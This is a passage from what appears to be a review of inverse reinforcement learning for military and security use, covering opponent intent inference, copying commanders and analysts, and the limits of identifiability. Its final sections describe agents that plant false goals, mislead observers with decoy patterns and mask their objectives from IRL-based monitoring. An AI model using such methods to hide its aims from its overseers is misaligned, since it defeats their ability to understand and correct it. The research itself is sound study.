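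Another option is to consider only recent behaviour. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) uses a neural network, without IRL, to predict an enemy aircraft's intent from its latest movements. A shorter window discards evidence of an abandoned goal sooner, but it also leaves less evidence about the current one.

Human commanders are much harder to test this way than radars. They make far fewer important choices, nobody can put exact prices on their options, and a single mistake can make a whole record fail Afriat's test. Krishnamurthy describes several ways to allow for mistakes, such as finding the largest share of choices consistent with each other. With two choices, that share is always at least one half, because any single choice is consistent with itself, so a short record can look fairly rational whatever the person did.

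A radar's objective also reveals little about the aim of the person using it. An air-defence crew might track an aircraft to shoot it down, warn it away or check that it isn't an airliner, and the radar could be optimising the same objective in all three cases. Knowing that objective might help a pilot predict the radar's next signal and jam it, but the pilot still wouldn't know whether the crew intended to fire.

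## Can it learn how a commander or an analyst decides?

IRL can also model a commander or analyst on one's own side. Unlike an opponent, this person can play through extra exercises and explain their choices afterwards. The resulting software might pass on some of their judgement to less experienced staff.

### A commander's thinking as a series of states

*A Framework for Dynamic Context-Centric Commander Decision Support* (Santos, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) models a decision-maker's thought process as an MDP. Its double transition model breaks a decision into smaller tasks. Each state is a stage in reaching the decision, and each action is a step such as collecting data, forming a hypothesis or drawing an inference. The reward reflects how close a stage is to the final decision. The paper's example is a hypothetical relief operation after Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in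 2013. The commander has to work out which areas are damaged, how many people have died and how to help.

Russell, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing a Commander's decision making style*, applied the model to naval warfare. Here the states represent the commander's focus and beliefs, which change as information arrives, and the actions are the commander's tasks. IRL calculates a reward for each action from the commander's past behaviour, which the researchers studied with an online naval game. The software is meant to generalise across problems and recommend what that commander might have done.

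Suppose that nine times out of ten, a captain in such a game who detects an unknown ship sends an aircraft to identify it before firing. Under the exponential rule with a beta of 1, identifying the ship has a Q about 2.2 higher than firing, because exp(2.2) is about 9. The software would recommend that this captain send an aircraft next time. If a captain fires immediately half the time, the two actions have the same Q, and the software has no clear recommendation.

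A commander's beliefs are much harder to observe than a ship's position, so the software has to estimate them from what the commander does. If an officer across the room tells the commander that another ship is hostile, the software may have no record of it and could then treat a well-informed shot as a rash one.

The choice of reward also matters. The 2016 version rewards progress towards a decision, while the 2017 version rewards progress towards the commander's goal. These can differ, since a captain who fires at once decides quickly but may sink a friendly ship.

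Russell and colleagues built game scenarios to evaluate rational, intuitive and spontaneous styles of decision-making, but their abstract describes the evaluation as still to come and gives no figure for how often the software's recommendations matched a commander's choices.

A follow-up by Kim, Veenhuis and colleagues (2019), *Analysis of Computational Models to Describe Individual Decision-Making Process*, compared several double transition models, each built from a couple of people, and concluded that the models captured individual characteristics. This is a useful first step, but an adviser also has to predict what its user will do in new scenarios better than a model of somebody else would. If a colleague's model predicted the captain's choices equally well, the software would have learned how people generally play the game rather than how this captain decides.

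Kim and colleagues also used data from SCOUT, a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. In related work, the group sorted SCOUT users into novices, intermediates and experts by self-assessment and highest score. The rewards that IRL inferred for experts clustered more tightly than those for novices.

Experts may have learned similar priorities, but the simulator may also allow so few ways to get a high score that high scorers would look alike whatever they cared about. If experts do share priorities, developers could combine data from several of them instead of collecting hundreds of decisions from one. The resulting model would reflect good practice, with less of any one person's style.

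### Copying a radar operator

There are more detailed figures for a more routine job. Angus Brown (2023), in *Application of machine learning and artificial intelligence techniques to improve autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, tried to copy the choices of a radar operator looking for illegal fishing from the air. In a simulator, the operator had three tasks:

1. Choose which vessels to investigate. The operator considers whether a vessel is in a protected zone, whether it broadcasts an identity, whether its size and speed fit that identity, and where it is heading.
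2. Decide whether to scan the vessel more closely, contact it and move towards it.
3. Steer around the vessel for a better view, then declare its activity illegal, leave or keep looking.

Brown split these tasks into nine decisions and compared two methods. A Bayesian network learned the probability of each choice directly from the information available, while the IRL program used a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. He trained them on up to 200 examples per decision (500 for steering) and tested them on another 100. He aimed to match the operator 95% of the time, a threshold from earlier research on what operators find usable.

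Both methods generally reached the target when Brown chose suitable categories for the data. The methods differed little, and the choice of categories mattered much more. Given only the previous steering move and its result, the programs matched 57% of the operator's next moves. Given the previous two moves, they matched more than 95% after 400 examples. Given three, the Bayesian network matched only 50% after 500 examples, because the extra detail created many more situations to learn.

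These results are less impressive because Brown played the operator himself, with advice from the defence company Leonardo. He had planned to use a professional from the company, but the pandemic prevented this. He had also built the simulator and chosen the categories, so the programs were learning from someone who already knew how they would describe his decisions.

Some of those decisions were also very simple. Both methods matched 96% of the choices between identified and unidentified vessels after only ten examples. Brown explains that the operator always picks the unidentified vessels unless he makes a mistake. A programmer could have written that as a one-line rule. Learning from behaviour would be most useful for judgements that an experienced operator can't easily put into words, and this experiment provides little evidence about those.

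Accuracy here means agreement with Brown. If he wrongly declared a boat's activity illegal, a program that did the same was scored as correct. A 95% match rate also leaves room for differences over a whole mission. If nine decisions each matched independently with that probability, all nine would match only 63% of the time.

Brown required the programs to always give the same answer in the same situation, because defence applications often require this. Such a program can't fully match a person whose choices vary. If an operator turns left 60% of the time and right 40% in identical conditions, the best it can do is always predict left and be correct 60% of the time.

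He preferred the Bayesian network for operational use because it can show an operator the probability behind each choice, while his IRL program gave no measure of confidence. The version of IRL he used has this weakness, but Bayesian IRL does produce probabilities. He had also planned to ask operators how much they trusted each method and to count how often they overrode it, but the pandemic prevented that too.

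### Ranking reports for an analyst

An analyst's main problem is often deciding what to read. CREST, a UK research centre on security threats, describes a tool called TIDE that learns which reports an analyst finds relevant. The analyst scores some reports, and the tool derives rules about what made them interesting, such as a name or a place. It then ranks the rest.

TIDE uses rough sets rather than IRL. Rough sets are a mathematical way of deriving rules from examples, even when some of the examples conflict. TIDE learns how the analyst scores reports, without modelling a sequence of actions or inferring what the analyst is trying to achieve.

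CREST describes a test with more than 450 invented intercepts about a planned terrorist attack in a European city. The participants were postgraduate students and several people from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Those using the TIDE tool scored about 20% of the reports themselves, compared with 65% for those without it, and finished 59 minutes sooner on average. They were 63 to 88% accurate, depending on the reports' risk level, compared with 59 to 74% without the tool. Some users also saw their group's judgements, which raised accuracy to 66 to 92%.

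The next table shows agreement between sets of scores as a rank correlation, with 1 for identical rankings.

| Group | Agreement with own earlier scores | Agreement with correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Without TIDE | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| With TIDE | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| With TIDE and group feedback | 0.88–0.92 | 0.70–0.87 |

Scores in the middle column would probably rise with any tool that reminded analysts of their own rules, even if those rules were bad. The right-hand column is better evidence, because the correct scores came from the senior intelligence expert who wrote the scenario. TIDE seems to have made people more accurate as well as more consistent, though CREST doesn't report how many took part. Group feedback could also spread mistakes, and CREST mentions the danger of groupthink.

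TIDE leans towards false alarms so that analysts are less likely to miss something important. But analysts may deliberately leave low-scoring reports unread, and then the tool gets no feedback on them. For example, if an analyst has never found reports about ports interesting, the tool ranks new ones low, and the analyst may skip them and miss a plot that involves a port. Analysts could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of low-ranked reports.

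Skipping reports to save time could also leave junior analysts less capable in a few years. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced defence analysts about how they worked. They found that routine reading gives analysts a sense of what is normal, which later helps them notice what isn't. The researchers want software to give people other ways to build this background knowledge, and to let experts challenge the software's reasoning and suggest alternatives.

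### An adviser that resembles its user

If a software adviser makes decisions the way a commander does, the commander can more easily predict its recommendations and may be more willing to accept them. Brown adds that software that behaves like today's operators departs less from current practice, so it should be easier to approve for use.

In *Cognitive shadow*, Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury (2013) proposed a tool that learns a person's usual judgements and looks for probable errors when the person departs from them. Like TIDE, it learns decisions directly rather than through IRL. The designers expected users to trust the tool because it was based on the users' own judgements.

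A tool that learns an operator's usual rule is best at catching random mistakes. Suppose an operator normally treats a ship with its transponder off as suspicious, but overlooks one in ten when tired. The model would flag the ones they missed. But if the operator always trusts ships with their transponders on, the model will learn the same rule and won't flag a smuggler who leaves one running.

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports data collected to train a newer version of Cognitive Shadow. Thirty-five people, mostly students, classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They were right about 81% of the time, but when they were wrong, they tended to underestimate the threat. In the three main scenarios, they correctly identified only 60 to 75% of the suspect vessels.

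A program that copied a typical participant would probably miss many of the same suspects. Copying people isn't necessary in this simulation, because the correct answer depends only on how many of a vessel's seven features look suspicious, and a program that counted them would make no mistakes. Developers turn to experts because real threat assessment rarely has such a clear rule, but the lack of one also makes an expert's consistent errors harder to detect.

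Schulze and colleagues haven't yet tested the adviser itself in this simulation. They plan to include a second model that estimates when the first is unreliable, so that users know when to ignore the first. That could help if the second model learns from correct answers. If it learns only from the user's decisions, it can detect when the first model is a poor match for the user, but not when both the first model and the user are wrong.

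Agreement with a copy is weak evidence that a decision is right. Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and an adviser does too but makes its mistakes independently. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right 94% of the time. If the adviser is a perfect copy of the analyst, it always agrees, and the answer is still right only 80% of the time. An analyst who took the copy for a second opinion would be far too confident. (How much weight people actually give to such advice is a question for experiments.)

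Software that copies a commander's decisions can also narrow the options the commander sees. If staff have ten workable plans and the software shows the three closest to the commander's past choices, the commander will pick one of those three. The software then records another similar choice, which strengthens its estimate of what to show next time. This narrowing may also make the commander easier for an enemy to predict. Staff could counter it by always including one plan that ranks well on other grounds, even if the software predicts that the commander will dislike it.

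### What would the commander choose on reflection?

An adviser could aim to reproduce what a commander did, serve the preferences behind those actions, or recommend what the commander would endorse after thinking it over. These aims can lead to different advice. Suppose the captain who usually identifies ships before firing now faces one that is closing fast and may fire first. A program that imitates past decisions would probably recommend sending the aircraft. An IRL program might recommend firing, if its features include danger to the captain's own ship and the record shows that the captain cares about that danger.

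But perhaps the captain hesitates because of a reprimand years ago for firing on a friendly ship. IRL would probably treat that hesitation as a strong preference for identifying ships, and might still recommend sending the aircraft. On reflection, the captain might prefer to fire. Biases like this are one way IRL's assumptions about choice can fail.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) separates a standard for good decisions from a description of how someone actually decides, including their biases. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* uses IRL to learn how people weigh rules against their own aims. It suggests that software could either imitate people's decisions or point out where those decisions could be better. Pointing out improvements requires some standard besides past behaviour.

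If a commander cooperates, part of that standard could come from reviewing their old decisions. Staff could replay each decision using only the information available at the time, so that knowing the outcome doesn't bias the commander, and ask whether the commander would do the same again. At two minutes each, reviewing 400 decisions (the number Brown's programs needed to learn steering) would take about 13 hours. Commanders may still defend bad habits, so a colleague could independently review some of the same cases.

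The software could then show "what you usually do" and "what you said you would want to do" as separate recommendations. A warning triggered by every departure from a commander's habits would flag good responses to new situations as well as mistakes. If the commander had said during the review that they would fire on a fast-closing ship, the software would have a reason not to warn them when they did.

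## Can behaviour alone reveal an objective?

Staff can ask a commander on their own side which of the commander's habits he or she would endorse. An opponent won't reliably answer such questions, so an analyst has to rely mostly on behaviour. Theorists call this problem identifiability, which is whether any amount of the available kind of data could single out the true reward function. Usually it couldn't. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, but some could seriously mislead a commander.

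### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the vessel example, Ng and Russell's conditions from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* allowed many different rewards, including a reward of zero for every action. However, some differences between rewards do not matter.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This happens when some combination of these changes turns one function into the other:

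- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding rewards that cancel out over time
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

Rewards at different times can cancel out. For example, suppose a smuggler has a discount factor of 0.9 per month and can borrow 90 now by agreeing to repay 100 next month. The loan is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to the smuggler, so a reward function that includes it predicts the same behaviour as one that ignores it.

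An opponent's mistakes help narrow down its possible objectives. A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which actions are best. An agent that follows the softmax rule, the exponential formula used for the vessel, also takes worse actions, and how often it takes each one shows how it ranks them. If the agent follows the rule exactly, unlimited data are enough to recover its ranking of every policy in that environment.

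That ranking may not hold in a different environment. Suppose two hackers' break-in attempts each succeed half the time. The first hacker values success at 2 and failure at 0. The second, whose employer pays for each attempt, values both at 1. An attempt is worth 1 on average to either of them, so they behave identically. The defender then installs a patch that cuts the success rate to 10%. An attempt is now worth 0.2 to the first hacker but still 1 to the second. If both could attack another target worth 0.5, only the first would switch to it.

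Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard IRL models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or discount factor change. This weakens the case for using IRL rather than imitation to predict behaviour in new situations. In the hackers' case, an analyst would need to have seen how each one responded to an earlier patch.

### Goals and mistakes can look alike

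Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an optimal agent in enough different environments would remove that ambiguity. A more serious problem, they say, is that the agent may not be optimal and the analyst doesn't know how it falls short. Observing it in more environments doesn't necessarily solve this.

Their argument separates an agent's reward function from its planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Suppose the vessel above the cable loiters every hour. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

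- The crew wants to loiter and does what it wants.
- The crew wants to leave and always does the opposite of what it wants.
- The crew has no preference and loiters regardless.

Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the analyst is free to choose the planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward.

Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that it doesn't help here. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three above add very little to that. Even reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. The explanation that the crew wants to survey the cable and plans well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it wants the opposite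 and plans as badly as possible.

The true explanation is probably more complicated than any of these. Perhaps the crew wants to survey the cable, plans fairly well, and gets careless at night. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that such details make a realistic explanation longer, so a preference for simpler explanations would count against it.

Their argument already assumes a perfect record of what the agent would do in every state, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. With that record, an analyst could predict the agent in that environment without knowing its goal. Ambiguity about the goal matters more to someone trying to influence the agent. For example, an offer to escort a vessel out of the area would annoy a crew that wants to loiter and please one that wants to leave.

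Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept the objection that nobody seriously believes in a crew that always does the opposite of what it wants. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar add that the necessary assumptions can be much weaker than perfect rationality. An analyst can fix some parts of the model in advance and estimate others, such as how biased the agent's beliefs are, from the data.

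This reply works against the perverse crew, but it leaves many military cases open. Suppose an enemy leaves a border town thinly defended. Its commander may not care about the town, or may care a great deal and have misjudged the threat. Both explanations are ordinary, but they imply very different responses to an attack on the town. Assumptions that people share at home may also fail abroad. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

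### Small errors in the model

An analyst therefore has to assume something about how the agent chooses, and that assumption will almost certainly be slightly wrong. This kind of error is called misspecification. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far it can distort the inferred reward.

They measured the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, and 1 means the opposite ranking. At about 0.5, the functions are nearly unrelated, as most pairs of reward functions are. The table gives their results for the softmax model, assuming unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function.

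| What the model gets wrong | Guaranteed limit on the error in the reward |
|---|---|
| Beta, by any amount | 0 |
| The discount factor, however slightly | None below 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities, however slightly | None below 0.5 |
| The agent's policy, however slightly | None below 1 |

So a wrong rationality parameter leaves the ranking intact, but the smallest error in the discount factor could produce a reward that has almost nothing to do with the real one. (The discount result requires only that actions affect what happens next.)

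The smuggler's loan shows how this can happen. The smuggler borrows 90 and later repays 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the smuggler is indifferent to the loan and accepts it half the time. An analyst who assumes 0.89 calculates that the loan should be worth 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1. To explain why the smuggler refuses half the time, the analyst infers a dislike of debt worth −1, which the smuggler doesn't have. If the loan is 90,000 and the repayment 100,000, the same error leads the analyst to infer a dislike worth −1,000.

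Small errors in the observed policy matter most when an agent is nearly indifferent. Suppose two crews choose by softmax, and one loiters 50.1% of the time while the other loiters 49.9%. The first slightly prefers loitering and the second slightly prefers sailing on, so their rankings are opposite and the distance between them is 1. Telling the crews apart with 95% confidence would take about 680,000 independent hourly observations, or 77 years.

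That example also suggests the results may be less alarming in practice than they sound. The distance ignores the strength of a preference, so a mistake about a crew that barely cares counts as much as one about a crew that cares intensely. The theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions. An analyst who could rule out very large rewards that cancel each other out would remove some of the worst errors. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might help, but point out that the true reward must be among those that remain.

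In their earlier paper, they assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct conclusions. The later theorems show that this is not guaranteed in general. The discount factor is also hard to determine, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

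The earlier paper by Skalse and Abate gives a good reason to prefer the softmax model to strict optimality. If the discount factor and transition probabilities are right, the softmax model leads to the right optimal policies for any agent that favours its best actions, however it distributes its mistakes among the others. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification.

Wrong assumptions about an agent's options can be just as harmful, as when an analyst doesn't know that the convoy's inland bridge is down. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites research in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

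### One guard and two ports

Even a correct model of choice may not be enough to reveal an opponent's objective when the opponent responds to the planner's policy. Suppose a smuggler can use port A or port B, and a guard spends every night at port A. The smuggler knows this and chooses a port each night by the softmax rule, with a beta of 1. An analyst considers two models of what the smuggler wants.

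| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of port A | 0 | 2 |
| Value of port B | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of meeting the guard | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of using port B when the guard is at A | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of using port A when the guard is at B | 50% | 98% |

With the guard at A, port A is worth 0 − 1 = −1 in Model 1 and 2 − 3 = −1 in Model 2. Port B is worth 1 in both. Both models therefore give the same probability of using port B:

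e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88

If the guard moves to B, both ports are worth 0 in Model 1, so the smuggler uses each half the time. In Model 2, port A is now worth 2 and port B is worth 1 − 3 = −2, which makes the probability of using port A:

e² ÷ (e² + e⁻²) = 0.98

The guard now meets the smuggler on 12% of nights. Moving the guard to port B would raise this to 50% if Model 1 is right and cut it to 2% if Model 2 is right. Another thousand nights of data with the guard at port A wouldn't help the analyst decide, because both models make the same predictions there. Those predictions also follow from any other model in which port B is worth 1 and the penalty for meeting the guard is 1 more than the value of port A.

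Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi published a general version of this result in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* in October 2026. They constructed a game in which, whatever fixed policy the planner uses, two possible opponents respond to it identically. If the planner changes policy, one opponent moves towards the action the planner wants and the other moves away from it, so the best policy against one is the worst against the other.

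No method that observes only the fixed policy can guarantee a good counter-policy with probability above one half, even with unlimited data. When beta is 1, "good" means within about 0.08 of the best possible result on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Learning by changing one's own policy

The planner can avoid this problem by varying its policy. Bergerault and colleagues designed a program that updates its estimate of the opponent's reward after every response. It then chooses the policy that should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most when the opponent next responds.

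The loss from acting on the estimate falls roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. Bergerault and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases. Their guarantee requires a warm-up phase, which can be very long if the opponent nearly always picks its best option, because such an opponent rarely reveals how it ranks the others.

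The guard at the ports could learn much faster by tossing a coin each night to choose a port. Suppose the smuggler knows the odds of the toss but not the result. Model 1 then predicts that the smuggler will use port B 73% of the time, and Model 2 predicts 27%. If the analyst initially considers the models equally likely, the odds in favour of one model reach 20 to 1 once the smuggler has used one port on three more nights than the other. This would take about six nights on average. The coin toss also catches the smuggler half the time under either model, so the guard does much better than before while learning.

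Bergerault and colleagues tested their program on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules and poachers among 23 locations. The poachers preferred valuable locations with few patrols.

After 1,600 poacher actions, averaged over 50 runs, the program did about as well on the original task as the best competing method, which had the advantage of observing poachers' responses to an already optimal patrol policy. The program had a clearer lead on ten new tasks, in which the rangers had different priorities. This fits the theory, since responses to one patrol policy may reveal enough to keep using that policy but not enough to design a different one.

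However, the simulated poachers followed exactly the softmax rule built into the program, which was also given the correct beta and the features that mattered to the poachers. The test therefore didn't measure how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong, and real poachers would probably be harder to learn from.

### When a test looks like a threat

The simulated poachers respond only to the current patrol policy. They don't remember earlier policies, consider why the rangers keep changing them, or attack anyone. The theory also measures only how well the planner's final policy performs, so losses during the learning phase don't count. These assumptions might suit an online shop experimenting with prices, but they don't suit two armies on a border well.

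Suppose a commander moves a brigade towards the border to find out whether the enemy cares more about a town or a bridge. The enemy can't easily tell this test from preparations for an attack, so it might put its forces on alert, send troops forward or strike first. The most informative tests may also be the most dangerous, because an enemy reveals its priorities most clearly when it has to choose what to defend.

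The response could also mislead the analyst. An enemy that only wanted to be left alone might mobilise because of the test, and a model that leaves this out could treat the mobilisation as evidence of aggression. If the commander then made a bigger move to check, the enemy would have even more reason to mobilise. An enemy that recognised the test might also fake its response.

Even small risks add up when learning requires many tests. If each test independently has a 1% chance of provoking a clash, 100 tests have a 63% chance of provoking at least one. The poaching simulation used 1,600 interactions. To keep the total risk below 5% over that many tests, the risk per test would have to be below about 1 in 31,000. Halving the error again would take about four times as many tests, which would roughly quadruple that total risk if the risk per test stayed the same.

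Before testing an armed opponent, a planner should check whether the competing models lead to different policies. If they don't, the planner may not need to find out which model is right. Even if they do, one policy might work tolerably well under all of them, like the guard's coin toss. The planner can also look for changes that nobody made as a test, such as storms, routine troop rotations or budget cuts.

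If a test is still necessary, announcing it as an exercise would make it less likely to provoke an attack. It would also make the result less informative, because an enemy that believes the announcement has less reason to defend what it values most.

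## What happens when the observed party hides its aims?

A survey crew that knows an analyst is tracking its ship has good reason to behave like a fishing crew. In the vessel example with a beta of 1, fishing boats loiter above the cable in about 27% of hours and survey ships in about 73%. Suppose the survey crew copies the fishing boats and loiters in three hours out of ten. Each hour of loitering multiplies the odds that the ship is surveying by about 2.7, and each hour of sailing on divides them by the same amount. After ten hours, the analyst's probability that the ship is surveying has fallen from 10% to 0.2%, and it will keep falling with longer observation if the crew keeps loitering at that rate.

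The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the crew chooses each action only for what it gains at sea, when the crew also cares what the analyst will conclude. According to *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), an ideal deceiver plans over both its own situation and the observer's belief. Sailing on for an hour leaves the crew less time to survey but makes the analyst less suspicious. An IRL program whose states describe only the ship can't represent that benefit, so it infers that the crew wants to make progress.

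Deception can also steer an opponent who acts on the goals it infers. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) simulates an agent that has to deliver an asset while a pirate tries to intercept it. The pirate heads for whichever of several goals it estimates is most likely. It soon works out where an honest agent is going, and the two race for the goal. In the paper's example, a deceptive agent lures the pirate towards a fake goal and reaches the real one safely.

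### Planting a false goal

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) tested deception against IRL. They simulated a network of five machines, one doing important work and four acting as decoys. Each machine could wait, defend itself or reset as its condition changed between normal and fully breached. An observer used IRL to estimate the network's rewards, then attacked the machine that seemed most important.

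To make the observer choose a particular decoy, the network's defender maximises:

reward − weight × (sum of squared gaps between actual behaviour and a planted pattern)

The defender plants a pattern in how often its machines take each action in each condition, which makes the decoy look important. A larger weight puts more emphasis on deception. Kim and colleagues tried this on three IRL methods, including Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and maximum entropy IRL. All three fit a reward to the totals the observer sees, which the defender controls.

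The table shows how the third method, a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL, did over 100 runs.

| What the defender wanted the observer to believe | Runs in which it chose the real machine | Runs in which it chose the intended decoy | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 99 | 0 | 100% |
| Any wrong answer | 0 | No single decoy intended | 98.04% |
| That one particular decoy was real | 0 | 100 | 99.95% |
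| That the real machine and a decoy were equally important | 36 | 64 | 99.99% |

The observer had 500 recordings of 500 steps each, so a shortage of data didn't cause its errors. At the setting where the neural network was wrong every time, the other two methods also rated the decoy above the real machine on average, so keeping its choice of IRL method secret may give an observer little protection. More deception didn't always work better. When the defender wanted any wrong answer, raising the weight on deception from 0.4 to 0.9 let the observer find the real machine in 42 runs.

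Deception probably sacrificed so little reward because Kim and colleagues set the decoys' rewards at 1% of the real machine's, so a decoy lost almost nothing by behaving oddly. An army that wants a fake attack to look real may have to commit actual troops and fuel. The simulated observer also did not account for possible deception, and the researchers leave observers that do to future work.

### Making a test less conclusive

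A radar may only need to stop its opponent from working out what it is optimising, without making the opponent believe anything in particular. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an agent expecting IRL should deliberately make slightly worse choices, so that its true strategy fits its behaviour badly. They assume that the observer uses a revealed-preference test, which finds all the explanations consistent with the agent's choices. The true explanation normally passes this test easily, and the agent tries to make it only just pass.

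In the earlier example with two drones, the radar maximizes total effort within its budget of 1, so it chooses (0, 2) at prices (1, 0.5) and (2, 0) at prices (0.5, 1). At the first prices, its second choice would have cost 2, which is 1 over budget. Because of that gap, its choices fit its true objective by a wide margin.

Suppose the radar instead chooses (0.2, 1.6) and then (1.6, 0.2). Its total effort falls by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, but the gap falls by 30%, from 1 to 0.7. If the radar always divides its effort equally, the gap disappears, but its total effort falls by a third.

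A radar can conceal its aims with less loss of utility when its utility has a smooth peak, because small departures from the best choice then reduce utility very little. *Meta-Cognition* (2022) simulated such a radar, with 20 noisy observations and a test that capped false rejections at 5%. The test would reject the radar's true objective 11% of the time when the radar gave up 0.001 of its utility, and 68% of the time when it gave up 0.043. The best possible utility in this simulation averages about 1.2 per response, so the second loss is no more than about 4%. A larger loss did not always produce a higher rejection rate, as one setting lost 0.077 and reached 74%, while another lost only 0.05 and reached 93%.

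If the observer rejects the radar's true objective, some other utility function may still fit, and the observer could end up confident in the wrong one.

A real radar would find it harder to mask its strategy than the one in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022). In the paper, the observer sends a whole batch of signals before the radar plans all its responses together, whereas in combat a radar has to respond to one manoeuvre before seeing the next. The radar also needs to know which IRL method the observer uses, and the observer must not know that the radar is masking its strategy.

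*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* simulates a radar that hides its budget, rather than its utility, by exceeding that budget. This might work if the budget is a self-imposed limit on power, but a radar can't use more power than its generator supplies.

### What the observer can still guarantee

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats the problem as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows its intent. The defender starts with a list of possible intents and a probability for each. Both see every move, so the attacker may want to hide its intent, but hiding it can mean passing up something valuable.

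The defender can't simply apply Bayes' rule to each move, because it would need to know how likely an attacker with each intent is to make that move, and that depends on how much the attacker is bluffing. Zhang and colleagues instead have the defender keep one running number for each intent, which is roughly a limit on how much an attacker with that intent could still gain. The defender updates these numbers without assuming any particular attacker strategy. In theory, the resulting plan limits the attacker's expected gain whatever the attacker does, even though the defender may never be sure of the attacker's aim.

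In one illustration, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery on two nights. The thief values a theft from the museum at 2/3 and one from the gallery at 1/3, and succeeds half the time if the guard is there. Old records wrongly suggest that the thief prefers the gallery. A guard who trusts the records goes to the gallery both nights and loses 4/3. A guard who tosses a coin to choose on the first night, then protects whichever place the thief chose that night, loses 5/6.

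This comparison assumes the thief goes straight for the museum. Against the second guard, the thief would do better to visit the gallery first, then rob the museum while the guard protects the gallery. The guard can limit this by following the evidence only seven times out of eight. The table gives the thief's average gain over both nights.

| Guard's plan | Thief visits the museum twice | Thief visits the gallery, then the museum |
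|---|---|---|
| Gallery both nights | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Coin toss both nights | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Coin toss, then the place the thief chose | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Coin toss, then that place 7 times in 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The last plan does slightly worse than always following the evidence against a thief who isn't trying to deceive the guard, but it has the lowest worst-case loss in the table. It also uses what the guard has seen, so when the thief goes to the museum, it does better than tossing a coin both nights.

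Zhang and colleagues then simulated attackers, each with one of ten possible intents, working through computer networks. Each step an attacker tried had an 80% chance of success unless the defender blocked it. Across 20 random networks of each size, attackers gained less on average against a defender using non-cooperative IRL than against one who had inferred their intent from earlier attacks. However, the earlier attacks generally had a different goal, so the comparison partly measures the harm from outdated data. The networks were also tiny, with 6 to 10 conditions for the attacker to achieve, such as gaining access to a particular machine.

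The researchers suggest that the defender did well because an attacker can deceive for only so long before it has to pursue its real goal. By then, a warning may come too late. They mention Operation Fortitude, the 1944 operation in which the Allies tried to convince Germany that they would invade France near Calais. German commanders kept forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings because they still expected the main attack to come there.

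### Hidden destinations and hidden beliefs

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, consider an observer trying to infer the destination of a moving agent that prefers to keep it secret. Their program starts with many guesses, called particles, each consisting of a destination, the size of the goal area and an arrival time. It predicts how an agent with each goal would move and gives more weight to guesses that fit the observed track. From time to time it drops the poor guesses, copies the good ones and adds some new ones at random, which could help it recover after settling on the wrong destination.

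Each prediction assumes that the agent heads steadily towards its goal, and the experiments cover only agents that do so. Wang and colleagues leave agents that hide their destination for future work. Their fast, accurate results therefore don't show that the program could identify the destination of an agent that takes a detour to hide it.

Reporting a single destination can be misleading. If three destinations each have a probability of about one third, the top guess is probably wrong, and the average of the three may be a place where the agent has no reason to go.

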